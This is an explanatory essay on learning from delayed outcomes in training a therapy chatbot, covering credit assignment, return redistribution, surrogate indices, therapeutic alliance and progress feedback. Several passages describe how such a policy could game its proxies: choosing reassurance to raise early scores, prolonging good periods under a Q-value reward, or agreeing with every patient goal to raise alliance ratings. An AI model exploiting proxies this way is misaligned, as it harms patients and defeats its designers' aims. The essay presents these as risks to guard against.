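Suppose outcomes have no noise. A course of therapy with the diary ends 1 point better than a course with neither the diary nor a sleep plan, and a course with both ends 3 points better. The diary must then be worth 1 point and the sleep plan 2. The learner assigns a value to every step this way and can then use any method that requires step feedback.

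Errors in these values may cancel out over the recorded episodes but not over the episodes that a new policy would produce. Even so, Jia and colleagues prove that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from than step feedback, "up to polynomial factors" in the length of the task, if the record contains each action, in each state, often enough compared with how often the new policy would take it. The record doesn't need to contain whole episodes like the new policy's, which would be hopeless to expect for a course of 900 replies.

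Those factors can still be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes learning from records alone. On a task with *H* steps, a learner that sees only final results needs on the order of *H*⁴/*ε*² episodes in the worst case to come within *ε* of the best policy. The known lower bound with feedback at each step is *H*³/*ε*². The extra factor of *H* appears even when nothing about the environment is uncertain, so it comes purely from compressing *H* rewards into one number. For a twelve-session course of therapy, that factor is 12 if each step is a session and 900 if each step is a single reply.

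Delayed feedback can also exponentially increase the number of episodes a learner needs. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does. If there are two options at each of 20 steps and only one sequence succeeds, a demonstrator who chooses at random will almost never succeed, and the failures contain almost no information about which step went wrong. By their bound, a learner may need more than 260,000 episodes to do reasonably well. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which, even when the learner can try new actions, it needs exponentially more attempts with outcome feedback than with step feedback.

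Therapy is probably closer to the additive case, since most patients can recover after a clumsy remark. But it fails the coverage condition because almost every conversation is unique. A clinic would have to summarize each conversation in a few features, such as the latest symptom score and the topic, and the guarantee would hold only if those features captured everything that matters.

Experiments on mathematical reasoning, where each step is right or wrong, have favored feedback on each step over feedback on the final answer alone. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels were better at picking a correct solution out of 500 than models trained on final answers, at every amount of data tested. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that step feedback needed about 6.7 times fewer examples for chains of 20 steps, and the paper's formula implies about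 22 times fewer for 100 steps. Such ratios grow only polynomially with chain length, so they are consistent with the findings of Jia and colleagues.

Training on outcomes can sometimes teach a model about the steps that led to them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes models that write a chain of thought before predicting whether a piece of reasoning succeeds. If the steps largely determine the result, a model that predicts accurately must have tracked them. The argument fails if the steps only loosely determine the result, or if the model can predict the result from the input without following the steps. Therapy has both problems because the final score depends mostly on the patient and the intake questionnaire alone predicts a good part of it.

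### Passing credit back through an episode

Return redistribution also turns one late result into many early ones. The best-known method, *RUDDER* (2018), trains a network to predict an episode's final result from the steps so far, then credits each step with the change in the prediction. If the predicted improvement is 5.0 points before the therapist proposes the diary and 5.3 afterward, the proposal gets 0.3 points immediately, and later steps don't affect its credit.

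The table shows the average number of episodes that three methods needed to learn an artificial task as the reward was delayed further. The Monte Carlo method credits every action with the final results that followed it, so it must average out whatever happened in between. Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, which is slow when the reward is many steps away.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
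|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

Delay hardly affected RUDDER here, but a network can learn to predict the result well in this task. In therapy, the prediction also changes when the patient brings news. If a patient answers "How was your week?" by mentioning a new job, the expected outcome rises, and a careless implementation would credit the question for the rise.

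*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler alternatives. One fits step rewards to the total by least squares, as Jia and colleagues do. Another gives every step an equal share of the result, much as outcome-weighted cloning gives every reply in a course of therapy the same weight.

The quantity redistributed to each step also matters. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal step reward, while the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) can reward the wrong behavior. *Q* includes how good the situation already is, so a chatbot rewarded with it at every reply could gain by prolonging the periods of therapy when the patient is doing well.

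Redistribution can't add information to the final scores. The network has to learn from those scores that the diary is worth 0.3 points, which takes many patients.

### Using an early measure in place of the outcome

A surrogate does add information, because it is a new measurement. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index. The clinic first takes past patients whose final outcomes it knows and fits a model that predicts those outcomes from early measures *S* and background information *X*:

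$$\mu(S, X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

It then randomly assigns new patients to the old or new policy, waits only for the early measures, and compares the average predictions for the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this. The choice of policy must be unrelated to the patients' prospects, which randomization ensures. The early measures must predict the final outcome in the same way for past and new patients. And once the clinic knows *S* and *X*, also knowing which policy a patient received must not help it predict the final outcome. This last assumption, called surrogacy, requires the policy to affect the outcome only through the early measures.

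Accepting these assumptions allows a much smaller trial. If the index has a correlation of 0.40 with the final outcome, the clinic needs only 16% (0.40²) as many patients, because the index leaves out the luck that comes later. Testing the diary would take about 1,000 patients per group instead of 6,300.

Surrogacy can fail in two ways, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). First, a treatment may have effects that the early measures miss. For instance, facing a feared situation can make a patient feel worse in week three and much better in week twelve. Second, an unrecorded factor may affect both the early measure and the outcome. Motivated patients, for example, improve early and have better outcomes, so the index will exaggerate what a policy achieves by raising early scores alone. In the worst case, called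 the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measure but worsens the outcome.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data from 200 Netflix experiments to predict effects at day 63. Statistical conclusions based on the predictions agreed with those based on the day-63 results about 95% of the time. But among changes with a significant benefit at day 63, the study reports recall of 79% and 65%, so the predictions missed roughly a fifth to a third of them. Agreement can still be high if most experiments find no effect.

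### Training a policy on a surrogate

Netflix used the index to judge changes that people had already designed. Training a policy on an index is riskier, because training searches for whatever raises the index most.

Suppose therapists use two techniques equally often. Reassurance improves the score at session four by 2 points, but only 0.2 points remain at the end of treatment. Planning activities improves it by 1 point, of which 0.8 remain. The average gain is 1.5 points at session four and 0.5 at the end, so an index that multiplies early gains by one-third correctly predicts these therapists' average final gain. A policy trained to maximize that index will always choose reassurance. The index predicts a final gain of 0.67 points for this policy, but patients gain only 0.2, less than the 0.5 they gained with the therapists.

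The index was accurate only for the therapists' mix of techniques, and training changed the mix. A learned reward carries the same danger, and in both cases a penalty for departing from the therapists' behavior limits it. The clinic can also keep collecting final outcomes and refit the index after each round, but then it must wait for those outcomes before it can trust each new policy.

Even so, a good index is better than a raw early measure. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of customer targeting, a policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. After the first month, the surrogate index recovered the treatment's effect on 18-month revenue. Revenue is a favorable case, though, because early revenue is part of the later total, while a patient's relief in week three may be gone by week twelve.

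### Symptom scores at every session

The most obvious surrogate for a final PHQ-9 score is an earlier PHQ-9 score. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an autosurrogate. A meta-analysis by Beard and Delgadillo found a correlation of 0.40 between early improvement and the result at the end of treatment, so early improvement accounts for about 16% of the variance in that result.

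Much of this correlation has nothing to do with the therapist, because some patients would recover anyway. Clark and colleagues cite studies in which 50% to 70% of people with recent depression or anxiety recovered within a few months under a family doctor's ordinary care, without formal psychological therapy. Such people improve early and recover under any policy, so early improvement is better at predicting who will recover than at showing which replies helped.

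A score from the next session would also avoid most of the luck that comes later, but measurement error would then be the main problem. In the running example, the final change has an SD of 6 points, and questionnaire error makes up 30% of its variance. If the real change builds up in equal, independent amounts over twelve weeks, the measured change over one week has an SD of 3.6 points and is mostly error. If the diary's whole benefit of 0.3 points showed within a week, the clinic would need about 2,250 patients per group, compared with 6,300 using the final score. If only half of the benefit showed by then, it would need about 9,000, which is more than it would need if it waited for the final score.

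Collecting scores at every session helps most clearly by reducing missing outcomes. In Doncaster, 99.6% of patients who attended at least twice had a last available score, even though many had left unexpectedly.

### The therapeutic alliance

The therapeutic alliance is the quality of the collaboration between patient and therapist, usually defined as agreement on the goals of therapy and how to pursue them, plus a personal bond. A clinic can measure it after any session by asking patients to rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other."

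*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), so alliance explains about 8% of the variance in outcome. The correlation was nearly the same, 0.275, in 23 studies of therapy over the internet. This consistency is impressive because the studies used 39 different measures of alliance, and even the well-established ones share less than half of their variance.

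A surrogate has to be available early, and early alliance predicts less, about 5% of the variance. A good alliance may also be partly a result of improvement, because patients who feel better tend to think more highly of their therapist. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, examined this in 17 datasets with 5,350 patients, comparing each patient's sessions with that patient's own average over the first seven. After a session with a better alliance than usual, symptoms tended to be lower at the next session. The alliance also tended to be better after sessions in which symptoms were lower than usual.

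The timing suggests that the alliance and symptoms affect each other, but it doesn't prove that a better alliance causes improvement. Good news at home could improve a patient's opinion of the therapist one week and their symptoms the next.

The alliance also cannot be mainly a measure of the therapist's general skill, because it explains about 8% of the variance in outcomes, while all lasting differences between therapists usually account for about 5%. Some of the correlation must come from the patient or from how well patient and therapist suit each other. Averaging the alliance over a therapist's patients removes much of this influence. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences in average alliance between therapists influenced outcomes more than differences in alliance among one therapist's patients. A clinic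 could therefore use average alliance as extra evidence when it ranks therapists.

The alliance has the same weakness as expert ratings when used as a reward for a chatbot. Agreeing with every goal the patient proposes would raise the score, even when a good therapist would have risked an argument.

### Giving therapists the scores

Trials of progress feedback test whether early scores can improve ongoing treatment. Therapists in these trials regularly see their patients' questionnaire results. Some systems also compare each patient's results with a curve computed from earlier patients and warn the therapist when someone is doing much worse than expected.

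The review *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest meta-analysis, which covers 58 studies, found that feedback improves symptoms by 0.15 SD, and by 0.17 SD for patients who are not progressing as expected. Feedback also reduces dropout, with an odds ratio of 1.19. If 20% of patients would quit without feedback, about 17% would quit with it.

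In the running example, 0.15 SD is 0.9 points on the PHQ-9. If the therapist effect is 5%, this is about two-thirds of the difference between an average therapist and one who is one SD better. The clinic wouldn't need to know who its best therapists are to get this gain. But in most trials, the questionnaire that therapists saw was also the measure of success, so patients and therapists may have paid special attention to it. Many trials were also too small to detect 0.15 SD, which takes about 700 patients per group. Some studies of severely ill patients found no benefit or even possible harm.

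The expected-progress curve is a simple value function, so a warning shows that a patient is doing badly but not what to do about it. This may be why feedback seems to work better with tools that help the therapist find the problem, such as extra questionnaires about motivation and the therapeutic alliance. In meta-analyses, feedback with such tools improved outcomes by 0.35 to 0.49 SD for patients who were not progressing as expected. De Jong and colleagues cite recent studies in which warnings alone did not help, and suggest that such warnings can demoralize therapists.

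Feedback can also improve an early measure without improving patients' outcomes. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a randomized trial in which trainees treating depression received ratings of their competence and suggestions for improvement. Their rated competence rose, so a developer who used it as a surrogate would have counted the feedback as a success. But their patients' depression did not fall any more than in the comparison group, and the alliance was no better.

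### What delay does to each method

Plain cloning doesn't use outcomes, so it needs no credit assignment and delay doesn't hold up training. A clinic can train on this week's sessions next week, including those of patients who are later lost to follow-up. Low-temperature sampling and inferring skill from behavior don't need outcomes either. Delay matters only when the clinic tests the clone. Testing whether it does 0.1 SD worse than the therapists would take 1,570 patients per group and a three-month wait after the last patient starts. A clinic can use early scores to stop a harmful clone sooner, even if they are too weak to show which of two good policies is better.

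Filtering by therapist also avoids most of the credit assignment problem, because it judges a therapist's work as a whole. Waiting for the last patient's result adds only about three months to the 20 months that a therapist with 60 new patients a year takes to see 100. Missing outcomes are the main problem, and collecting scores at every session is a good remedy. Filtering by episode is more vulnerable, because one missing or misleading score decides whether a whole transcript stays in the data.

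When a clinic weights cases by their outcomes, all 900 replies in a course of therapy get the same weight, based on one final score, even the replies that made things worse. More data averages out some of this noise, but slowly. With methods that alternate practice and retraining, the delay also recurs in every round. The laundry-folding robots made 300 attempts between rounds of training, while the clinic with ten therapists needs six months to enroll 300 patients and three more to learn the last results. The clinic could weight cases by an early index instead, but repeated rounds would push the policy toward whatever raises early scores.

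Value learning can make the most use of early measures. With a symptom score at every session, it can treat therapy as twelve steps instead of 900 and update its estimates each week. But these updates use the estimated value of the next state in place of the final outcome, so every state serves as a surrogate. If a patient leaves session four calmer because the therapist avoided a painful subject, and the recorded state includes only the lower score, the value function will credit the avoidance. Final outcomes can correct this, but only after treatment ends, and only if the clinic can still reach the patient.
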